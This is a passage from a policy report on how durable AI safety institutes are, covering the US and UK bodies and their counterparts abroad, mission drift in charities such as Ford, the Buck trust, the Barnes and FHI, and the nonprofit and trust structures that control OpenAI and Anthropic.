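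The centre kept publishing other work. It had evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and it later posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring "uplift", roughly the extra ability a person gains from using AI. The comment period for NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) runs until February 2027. The centre seems to have stopped publishing how American models perform, while continuing to publish testing methods and assessments of Chinese models.

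This is a serious loss even if the testing continues, because outsiders used the reports to check companies' claims about their own models. It is also hard to judge how good a testing body is if nobody outside government can see its results.

The centre has also been missing from some of the government's main decisions on AI risk. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. It lifted the restriction at the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. According to Сизов's story, the centre was not prominent in that episode, and it was not among the agencies the White House named in July for a new programme on software vulnerabilities.

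In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new federal process for advanced models and reported that the details of the process were largely confidential. Around the start of November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that a White House office had declined to hand over key documents about the government's voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Without those documents, it is hard to say how much of the testing the centre does, or whether a company has ever changed a release because of the testing.

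### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could now alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. NIST's reputation rests on technical work that both parties trust, and direct ties to the president's staff put that reputation at risk. A more hopeful view is that the office, with $10 million and no permanent head, had little independence to protect and might get more attention and money by being closer to the president.

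Both readings could turn out to be true, since an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. If the hopeful reading is right, the centre should get a larger budget and a permanent director. It had neither by early November, though the arrangement was only weeks old. The critics' reading is harder to test because the centre was told to stop publishing months before the new reporting line began. Without publications on American models, outsiders cannot tell whether the White House has altered the centre's findings. The best evidence against the critics would be a public report that embarrassed an American company.

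Some in Congress already treat the White House as the decision-maker for the centre. In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for the centre to have the budget and technical expertise to keep up with frontier models. They sent the request to the head of the White House task force on super intelligence and to the president's science adviser, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

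### The bill to put the centre into law

The centre still exists only because the executive branch wants it to. Lewis found that US agencies with a basis in statute ended at about half the rate of others, so a law could considerably improve the centre's chances of survival.

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a broad draft law on AI. It would have written existing federal programmes into statute and overridden many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a narrower Obernolte bill that dealt only with the centre.

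Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the current budget but only about a quarter of the British one. Obernolte himself called the sum "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove a cap on the number of technical experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money every year and could provide less.

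The bill would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would presumably override the president's order on terminology, which applies only as far as the law permits.

In July lawmakers introduced another part of the broad draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It proposes audits and transparency reports for the developers of the most advanced models. By early December there was no sign that the full House had voted on the bill for the centre. That bill's unanimous support in committee suggests that few members want to abolish the centre, but it does not show that many will spend floor time or money on it.

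### Britain's taskforce, safety institute and security institute

The Conservative government announced the British taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and named its chair that June. Eighty-one days later, by CFG's count, the taskforce had hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI and had put Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known scientists, on its advisory board. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, as quoted in *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site.

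The institute moved quickly largely because it was well funded. The taskforce started with £100 million, and the government promised to keep the institute's yearly funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030. The Associated Press comparison implies funding of about $80 million a year in 2026. The institute could afford an office in San Francisco to recruit people from AI companies, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff.

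Like its American counterpart, the institute has no statutory basis. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a minister could close it or rewrite its mission without Parliament's approval. Its first real test came in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservative government that had created it. Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and CFG thought such rules might damage the institute's relations with those companies.

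Labour kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also added a team to work with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

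This change and the American one four months later both replaced "safety" with national security. But the American mandate also gained duties to promote the national industry, while the British institute gained a team on crime and kept working on whether people can control advanced AI. In July 2025 the British institute launched a fund of about £15 million for outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend.

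The institute has also kept publishing results about named American models. On 1 December 2026 it reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test was easier than a real attack, because nobody was defending the network and the models' safeguards were switched off. The US centre seems to have stopped issuing public reports of this kind. The two bodies still cooperate, and NIST lists a joint exercise in its 2026 announcements.

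### Institutes elsewhere

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that seven jurisdictions had some version of a safety institute by October 2024 and that India was consulting on one. Governments created some of these institutes from scratch and relabelled existing organisations to form others. Singapore, for instance, gave the role to a research centre it had opened in 2022.

The names below are the latest known ones. For Korea, Singapore, Canada and India they date from 2025, so a later change is possible.

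| Body | Founded | Legal basis | Name | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Unit of a government IT agency | AI Safety Institute | Evaluation methods; guidance on handling AI incidents |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Unit of a state research institute; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also provides for it | AI Safety Institute | Testing and research |
| Singapore | June 2022; safety institute since May 2024 | Government-funded research centre | AI Safety Institute | Testing, safer model design, identifying AI-made content |
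| Canada | November 2024 | Programme of the industry ministry | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research, with C$50 million over five years |
| India | January 2025 | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Research through universities and other partners |
| European Union | 2024 | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act | AI Office | Enforcing the AI Act; codes of practice |

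Only the EU AI Office can compel companies to act, because the AI Act lets it demand information from the developers of AI models and impose penalties. CFG argued in 2024 that it was not really a safety institute, because its main job was regulation. More than 104 days after its launch, the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist. On this evidence, the EU was slow to staff the body that would be hardest to abolish, while Britain quickly staffed one that would be easier to abolish.

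There is little recent evidence about the other institutes. Japan AISI had published a paper on responding to AI incidents by January 2026, which shows that it was active but not how well it was working. No Asian institute has published a series of model tests comparable to the British institute's, and neither has the Canadian one. An institute that began with a small budget and few results could shrink considerably before anyone abroad noticed.

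### The international network and the summits

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU announced a network through which their institutes would share findings and run joint tests. The network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, first met in San Francisco that November. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has published a list of good practices and open questions under the new name, according to NIST's announcements, so it is still active.

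The new name leaves out both "safety" and "institutes". This suits a network whose American and British members have both dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name also describes a narrower task. Governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to run a fair test, so the change may have helped keep the United States in the network. But a network for measurement has less reason to say what should happen when a model fails.

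The international AI summits have moved further from safety than the institutes have. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The next was called the AI Seoul Summit, though safety was still its main subject. France hosted an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

At the Seoul summit, governments and companies agreed to develop shared thresholds for the point at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks, and CFG expected them to confirm the thresholds at the Paris summit. The Paris declaration contained none. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. The summits have continued on schedule, but after the second one, in Seoul, they stopped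 being a way to set limits for dangerous models.

### Which of these changes count as endings

The table scores each body on its name, mandate and capacity.

| Body | Name | Mandate | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2025 | Changed | Partly changed: duties to industry added, basic safety research gone | Same budget |
| United States, by November 2026 | Changed again | Same on paper | Weaker: staff departures, no permanent head |
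| United Kingdom | Changed | Narrowed to security, with crime added | Kept |
| Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India | Kept | No known change | Unclear |
| EU AI Office | Kept | Kept | Slow start, unclear since |
| International network | Changed | Narrowed to measurement | Unclear |

Lewis counted a surviving body as ended only if its name, location and functions changed together, so he would have counted no endings among the institutes. The US institute changed its name and some of its functions in 2025 but stayed inside NIST. It would meet his definition if its informal line to the White House became a formal transfer, with another new name and new functions. Greasley and Hanretty's broader definition would add no endings, because no institute has merged, split or been absorbed.

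The fact that none of these institutes has ended is weak evidence that they are durable. The eight national and EU bodies have existed for a combined total of about 20 years, counting Singapore's from 2024. If they ended at the rate of 3.9 percent a year that Lewis's data imply for ordinary American agencies, we would expect 0.8 endings in that time, with a 46 percent chance of none.

If a new name counts as the end of an organization, there have been three endings, two American and one British. Three endings in 20 body-years is a hazard of 15 percent a year, or a half-life of 4.6 years. With so few events, the true hazard could be anywhere from about 3 to 44 percent a year, and the two American changes were probably not independent.

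Counting names also gives odd results in this group. It treats the renaming of autumn 2026, which barely changed the centre's duties, the same as the one in 2025, which changed its purpose. Neither definition covers the June 2026 instruction to stop reporting on leading models, although this was probably the most important of the three changes for anyone outside government who relied on those reports.

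## How foundations and charities drift from their purpose

A charity's founding text may stay the same for decades while its work moves away from it, without any decision that an outsider could point to. This mission drift is harder to spot than a change to a safety institute's mandate, which a minister can rewrite in a day but anyone can check by comparing the old text with the new. Mission drift matters for AI because much of the early work on AI safety took place in charities and university institutes that depended on donations.

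### Why organizations drift

The sociologist Robert Michels described one cause of this drift in *Political Parties* (1911), a study mainly of Germany's Social Democrats. A mass party needs full-time officials to run its finances, newspapers and campaigns, and they soon know far more about it than its members do. The party also pays their wages, so they would lose their livelihoods if the police banned it. Michels argued that the officials therefore grew cautious and came to treat the party's survival as the goal, although it existed to transform society.

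Michels called this an "iron law of oligarchy", which is too strong. In the 1950s Seymour Martin Lipset and two colleagues described an American printers' union whose members regularly voted out one internal party and replaced it with the other. But a foundation has no members who could vote anyone out, and its trustees usually choose their own successors. Once the founder is gone, professional staff face even less resistance than the party officials Michels described.

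An organization can also drift because it needs outside support. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and improve land use in a poor region. To win local acceptance, the authority ran its farm programme through state agricultural colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers. Those allies defended its electricity programme in Washington. In return, the authority gave up its policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs, and it sided against other federal agencies trying to help poor tenant farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its decisions to head off a threat. A charity that takes on a large new donor can similarly end up giving up some of its aims in return for support.

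Success is a third cause of drift. David Sills's *The Volunteers* (1957) studied the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which Franklin Roosevelt had founded in 1938 to fight polio. In 1955 a trial showed that the Salk vaccine, which the foundation had funded, worked. The foundation still had a national network of chapters and volunteers, many of whom valued the organization for its own sake, and Sills expected it to look for a new purpose. In 1958 it took up birth defects, and it survives today as the March of Dimes. Strictly speaking, this was a change of mandate rather than drift, because the leadership decided on it openly, and it is hard to see who was harmed.

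### The Ford Foundation

Edsel Ford set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with a charter that committed it only to "scientific, educational and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare", and no donor specified a narrower purpose. The foundation became enormous largely for tax reasons. If the family had inherited the Ford Motor Company stock that went to the foundation, they would have owed more than $300 million in tax and would have had to sell so many shares that they lost control of the company.

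Edsel's son, Henry Ford II, was the last family member on the board when he resigned on 11 December 1976. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group critical of large foundations, quotes his letter in *Foundation Watch*. He called the foundation "a creature of capitalism" and thought many professionals in philanthropy would find this shocking. The letter also had other complaints, some about top-down philanthropy, but Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that the press concentrated on the one about capitalism.

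An earlier dispute over a hospital shows how little influence the family had left. The Henry Ford Hospital, which served poor people in Detroit, needed money, but the foundation turned down three requests from Henry's brother Benson. When Henry asked, the foundation's president, McGeorge Bundy, told him hospitals were not part of the programme. According to the Capital Research Center, another trustee eventually changed Bundy's mind, and the foundation gave the hospital $100 million and warned that it would give no more.

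It is less clear that the foundation had abandoned its purpose. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2018) points out that Henry Ford II had appointed the committee that drafted the foundation's mission and played a dominant part in choosing its senior officers. The staff he complained about were carrying out a programme he had helped to create. The foundation had drifted from what the family later wanted, but hardly from its charter, which allowed almost anything. The quarrel lasted for decades. A Fortune essay (2024) celebrating the reconciliation acknowledged that the foundation's reputation had suffered.

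### When a court can change a purpose

Trustees can reinterpret a vague charter on their own, but they usually need a court to get around a precise one. Under the doctrine of cy pres, from the Law French for "as near as possible", a court can redirect a charitable trust whose purpose has become illegal, impossible or impracticable. Traditionally, the court must find that the donor had a general charitable intent and did not want to fund only this one project. It must then choose a new purpose close to the old one. In *United States v. 263.5 Acres of Land, more or less, Marin County* (1944), a federal court applied the rule to a bequest for disabled and blind people in Marin County, California, and explained that changed circumstances need not make a trust fail if the will shows a general charitable intent.

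A related doctrine, deviation, lets a court change how trustees carry out a purpose without changing the purpose itself. For example, the court might lift a ban on certain investments.

The best-known test of cy pres also came from Marin County. Beryl Buck, a widow who died there in 1975, left $7.6 million for the needy and for other charitable purposes in the county (Augsburger, Chang and Meehan, *The San Francisco Foundation*, 1998). Most of the bequest was stock in a small oil company, which Shell bought in 1979. By 1986 the trust was worth $420 million.

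The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the trust, had to spend about $17 million a year in Marin County, one of the richest counties in the country. It asked the court for permission to spend the money in neighbouring counties too, arguing that Buck would never have restricted the gift to Marin if she had known how large it would become. Marin County and several of its charities opposed the petition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legal Battle Intensifies Over Marin Charity Trust*. Dale (1987) judged in *The Buck Trust* that the foundation could win only if the courts stretched the meaning of "impracticable".

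The parties settled in the sixth month of the trial, and in August 1986 Judge Homer Thompson ruled that the money would stay in Marin. He held that a purpose does not become impracticable just because the money would do more good elsewhere. The San Francisco Foundation transferred the trust to a new Marin foundation and received more than $6 million for legal fees and transition costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement Reached in Legal Battle Over $420-Million Charitable Trust*.

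Buck's purpose therefore survived intact, but poorer people across the bay missed out on a great deal of help. A model law issued in 2000, and since adopted by most US states, added "wasteful" to the grounds for cy pres, a ground that would have fitted the foundation's argument much better.

The Barnes Foundation had too little money. Albert Barnes, who died in 1951, had left a collection of Impressionist and modern paintings to a school he founded in Merion, outside Philadelphia, on condition that the pictures stay there. In 2002 the foundation's board asked to move the collection into the city and to expand from 5 trustees to 15. Three philanthropies had promised to help raise $150 million, but only if the collection moved. This is a very direct example of Selznick's mechanism, because new funders set the terms on which the organization could continue.

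Judge Stanley Ott treated the request as a case of deviation. In January 2004 he ruled that the move might be allowed if it was the least drastic departure from Barnes's wishes. Super Lawyers' *Keeping Matisse in the Hood* says he told the board to find out how much it could raise by selling art that was not on display, and whether the move made economic sense. He approved the move that December after concluding that such sales would probably not raise enough money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004). In 2011 he refused to reopen the case, and the new gallery opened five miles away the following year.

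Whether the Barnes drifted depends on what its purpose was. *Court Ruling Could Influence Restrictions Donors Place on Bequests* (2005), an opinion piece in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, warned donors that the court had set aside a key instruction. *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle*, a reply in the same publication, said that the charter's mission, education and the appreciation of art, had never been in question. The reply is right about the law. But Barnes thought the way his pictures hung together in that building was itself the teaching method, so he probably would not have accepted a distinction between the foundation's purpose and its administration.

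A founder who wants to prevent drift has to decide how precisely to define the purpose. A definition that is too precise can restrict the money too tightly, as it did in Marin. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, faced this choice when it planned a fund meant to last for generations. *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge* suggested a fixed objective of "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", which leaves room for new moral insights but is so broad that nobody could prove a breach. The OpenAI nonprofit's aim of benefiting humanity has the same weakness.

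### Foundations that closed on purpose

Some founders have avoided the problem by setting an end date for their foundations. Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, helped pay for about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. He distrusted perpetual endowments and required his fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948. The industrialist John Olin watched the Ford Foundation move away from its founder's politics and decided his own should not last forever. It spent heavily on conservative legal and economic scholarship and closed in 2005, 23 years after he died. Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune before he died, according to InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett’s Giving Pledge is 15 years old*. His foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, closed in 2020.

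Closing the foundation limited drift, because most of the money was spent by people who had known the founder or at least knew what he wanted. It also ruled out a takeover by later staff like the one at Ford. Few donors do this. The Giving Pledge is a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, and InvestmentNews reports that 79 percent of the $201 billion given by its original signatories went into private foundations, which can hold the money indefinitely.

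The drawbacks of spending early are easy to overlook because they come later. The Rosenwald Fund's money and knowledge of Southern education would have been very useful when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools, but the fund had closed six years earlier. Olin's grantees had to find other funders. A fund that spends early also gives up investment growth. At a real return of 5 percent a year, money doubles in about 14 years.

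A perpetual foundation doesn't necessarily get that growth either. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, and *Investing with Purpose* (Binfarè and Zimmerschied, 2023) found that a cautious portfolio loses real value over time under this rule. A foundation can therefore lose capacity slowly without anyone deciding to wind it down.

### What the numbers show

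Hardly anyone has measured drift directly. Brian Galle came closest in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, which combined data on foundations' donors with a large archive of tax returns. The ratio of administrative expenses to grants rose by about 12 percent as soon as a foundation's last living donor died, for example from 10 cents per dollar granted to about 11. The timing suggests living donors had been keeping costs down. But a foundation can pay its staff more and still fund what its founder wanted, so this is better evidence of weaker control over managers than of a changed mission.

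Most other estimates come from a debate about whether donors should invest their money and give it away decades from now. The answer depends heavily on the chance that the fund will be lost or end up serving other aims. Michael Dickens collected the available figures in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* (2020), and Sjir Hoeijmakers of Founders Pledge did the same in *The case for investing to give later* (2020).

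| What is lost | Rate per year | Half-life | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets, to a nationwide seizure | 0.05–0.07% | 1,000–1,400 years | Russia and China, out of 23 countries, 1900–2018 |
| A long-lived institution, to drift or seizure | 0.5% | 140 years | An economist's quick look at about a thousand years of institutions |
| A committed donor's purpose, with trustees as a safeguard | 2% | 35 years | Hoeijmakers's guess |
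| A US nonprofit, for any reason | 3–5% | 14–23 years | Exit rates |
| An individual's commitment to giving | About 10% | 7 years | Surveys of effective altruists |

These rates lead to very different decisions. Suppose a fund earns 5 percent a year after inflation and spends nothing for 50 years. If it faces a 0.5 percent yearly risk of total loss, its expected value grows about ninefold. With a 4 percent risk, it grows by only about half, and with a 10 percent risk, it falls to about 6 percent of the starting amount.

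All of these rates are uncertain. The economist Philip Trammell, who gave the 0.5 percent figure, called it "very tentative" in an interview and said it was based on a "cursory look". The seizure rate is based on two revolutions in about 2,700 country-years, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.27 percent. The figure for individuals may be too low. One of the surveys behind it found that about 60 percent of people were still involved after four or five years, which implies that 10 to 13 percent leave each year, and a poll of one person's contacts implies 16 percent. Dickens wrote in a later post, *Reverse-engineering the philanthropic discount rate*, that one can only speculate about drift and expropriation.

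A long list of failures may provide little information if many of them share a cause. Over the centuries, states and conquerors seized many of the Islamic charitable endowments known as waqfs, which their founders had meant to be permanent. Trammell argues that those closures were not independent, since a single conquest could end many endowments at once, so thousands of failures might amount to only a handful of separate events. A critic who quotes him in *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* replies that the endowments failed all the same, and that no known legal structure has reliably protected such a fund for centuries. Both points hold, because linked closures make the yearly failure rate more uncertain without making any single endowment safer.

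For AI safety charities, the nonprofit exit rate of about 4 percent is a more sensible starting point than 0.5 percent, because most of them are young, have no endowment and depend on a few donors, unlike the institutions Trammell had in mind. The 4 percent rate is also almost identical to the rate for Lewis's federal agencies. It covers only closures, so any drift among the surviving charities would be additional.

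The Ford, Buck and Barnes cases are useful for showing how drift happens, although in one of them the court prevented it. They are a poor basis for estimating how common drift is, because they are famous for having gone wrong, and thousands of other foundations may quietly do what their founders asked. The public heard about these three because a relative, a county or a group of art lovers was willing to fight, so they probably also exaggerate how dramatic drift is. Conflict and drift don't always occur together. In most charities, nobody outside has both the legal standing and the motive to object, since enforcement usually falls to a state attorney general with many other things to do.

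### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford kept its purpose but lost its capacity and then closed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with funding for three years, to study humanity's long-term prospects. It helped establish AI safety, AI governance and the study of human extinction risk as academic fields. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's first researchers, lists the mission statements from its website. Their wording changed many times, but the goal remained research on large questions about the future.

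Funders pulled FHI away from its purpose in its early years. Sandberg writes that its few researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. A reinsurance company that wanted research on its own industry's risks supplied about a fifth of the institute's money up to 2016. Larger donors later reversed this. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million with few conditions, at the time the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and FHI was free to choose its own topics. Dependence on a new funder can cause drift, but it can also undo it if the funder wants what the founders wanted.

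However, FHI could not spend the money without the faculty's administration, and a large part of the grant went unspent. In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. By mid-2022 the institute had shrunk from a peak of about 40 staff to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Former staff blame bureaucracy, and once counted 308 emails to get one small grant released. Ough also reports the case against FHI in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. A former colleague wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and a senior researcher who resigned in 2021 told Bostrom that he had neglected relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI put too little into that relationship. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the operational capacity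 to manage FHI. In January 2023, a racist email he had written in 1996 became public and led to his suspension while the university investigated. This can't have started the decline, because the freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

A survival table would list the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) as surviving until 2024, about four years after it lost the freedom to hire. Its 19-year lifespan was fairly ordinary, since 47 percent of organizations would last that long at an exit rate of 4 percent a year. FHI was unusual in having money and a clear purpose when it closed. But it did not control its own payroll, and neither do AI safety institutes inside a ministry or agency.

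FHI's senior staff considered leaving Oxford but stayed because they valued the university's name. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional academic neighbour, also closed, in July 2025, after seven years. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. It became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which is still operating.

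## Nonprofit and trustee control of AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic face more pressure than most charities to drift from their missions, because each has promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit while taking very large sums from investors. Each has therefore given the power to choose directors to a body that exists to serve its mission.

### Who appoints the directors and who can sue them

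In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can sue them for neglecting shareholders' interests. For example, the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner (interviewed in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

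A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission and usually choose their own successors. The attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). A member of the public who thinks OpenAI has betrayed its mission generally has to persuade an attorney general to act.

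A public benefit corporation is a company with shareholders and a stated public purpose. Its directors may pursue that purpose and the interests of people the company affects, as well as profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance these aims, and they need at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Courts also defer to informed directors with no conflict of interest, so such a suit would be hard to win. Because the legal form allows directors to put the mission first but does little to make them, whether they do so depends heavily on who appoints them.

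### OpenAI from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, so the law barred it from paying profits to its founders or donors. Elon Musk gave it about $44 million over the next two years, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

In March 2019, OpenAI created a subsidiary that could pay investors a return, because it needed far more money than donors would give. It capped the first investors' return at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The ban on private profit no longer covered most of OpenAI's work, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and could put the mission ahead of investors. The board was also mainly responsible for enforcing the cap.

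OpenAI's stated mission changed too. In 2015 it aimed to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter promised to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Its tax filings from the early 2020s still included the phrase about financial return and said that OpenAI's AI would benefit humanity "safely". The filing for 2024 omitted both that phrase and the word "safely". Unlike the trustees of the Buck bequest, OpenAI did not need a court's permission for these changes, because a nonprofit corporation's board can usually amend the corporation's purpose.

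On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

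All the legal constraints stayed in place that week. The board could still legally dismiss the chief executive, and no court or regulator ordered it to take him back. But the company was worth little without its staff, so the board could not use this power against their united opposition. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. The episode therefore doesn't show what staff would do if a board tried to stop a model that the staff also thought was dangerous.

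### The restructuring and the attorneys general

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation outside the nonprofit's control. OpenAI said the nonprofit would concentrate on "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science", as quoted by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the change. SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its funding conditional on a restructuring.

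Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's plan to restructure in October 2024, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also examined it. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, it still accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change of plan to pressure from the two attorneys general.

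The attorneys general let OpenAI's revised plan go ahead in late October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth $130 billion, about 26 percent of the new corporation, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also received Class N stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors. The foundation can also remove directors, but neither attorney general described that power as "sole" in their document.

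This restructuring ended the profit cap. If the old caps would have limited investors to a total of C, the nonprofit would have received V − C from a company worth V. It now gets 0.26V. The old terms would have paid it more whenever V − C > 0.26V, or when V was more than about 1.35C. (This leaves out dilution and a warrant that could give the nonprofit more shares.) The cap had been designed for extreme success, in which AGI would make a few investors extremely rich. The nonprofit gave up most of the gains it would have received in that case in exchange for a large stake in ordinary success.

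The nonprofit's charitable mission survived, and so did its control of the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds several protections:

- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
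- The corporation cannot change its mission without the nonprofit's written approval.
- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of mission or control.

The San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute over these terms. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, so it should outlast the officials who negotiated it. However, a later attorney general could agree to end it or neglect to enforce it. It is also stronger against outsiders than against the nonprofit's own directors, who may give up the Class N stock. The memorandum entitles California to notice of major changes but does not spell out a veto. But Bonta reserved all his rights, so he or a successor could still sue.

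By autumn 2026 there was some evidence on how OpenAI was meeting the conditions, mostly from Not For Private Gain (2026) and Stokel-Walker.

| Condition | What was known by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can halt releases | It had formally asked for two models to be delayed |
| Within a year, two directors sit only on the nonprofit's board | Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, from the start; Paul Christiano from September 2026 |
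| Only the mission counts on safety issues | OpenAI had not published what it treats as a safety issue |
| The company gives the nonprofit the resources it reasonably needs | The nonprofit had hired people for grant-making, but there was no public sign of staff for oversight |
| The company reports publicly each year on its mission | First report due around the end of October |

Christiano was appointed about a month before the deadline. He is an AI safety researcher who was one of Anthropic's first trustees and then worked at the US AI Safety Institute.

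### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found unanimously that he had filed too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case.

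The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a charitable promise (Michigan Public, 2026). The verdict shows only that this donor waited too long to sue, though it is often described as a vindication of the restructuring. The verdict leaves the two attorneys general as the main enforcers of the mission. The trial was still useful to outsiders because Kolter testified about the two delayed models.

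### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021 and has never been controlled by a charity. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years.

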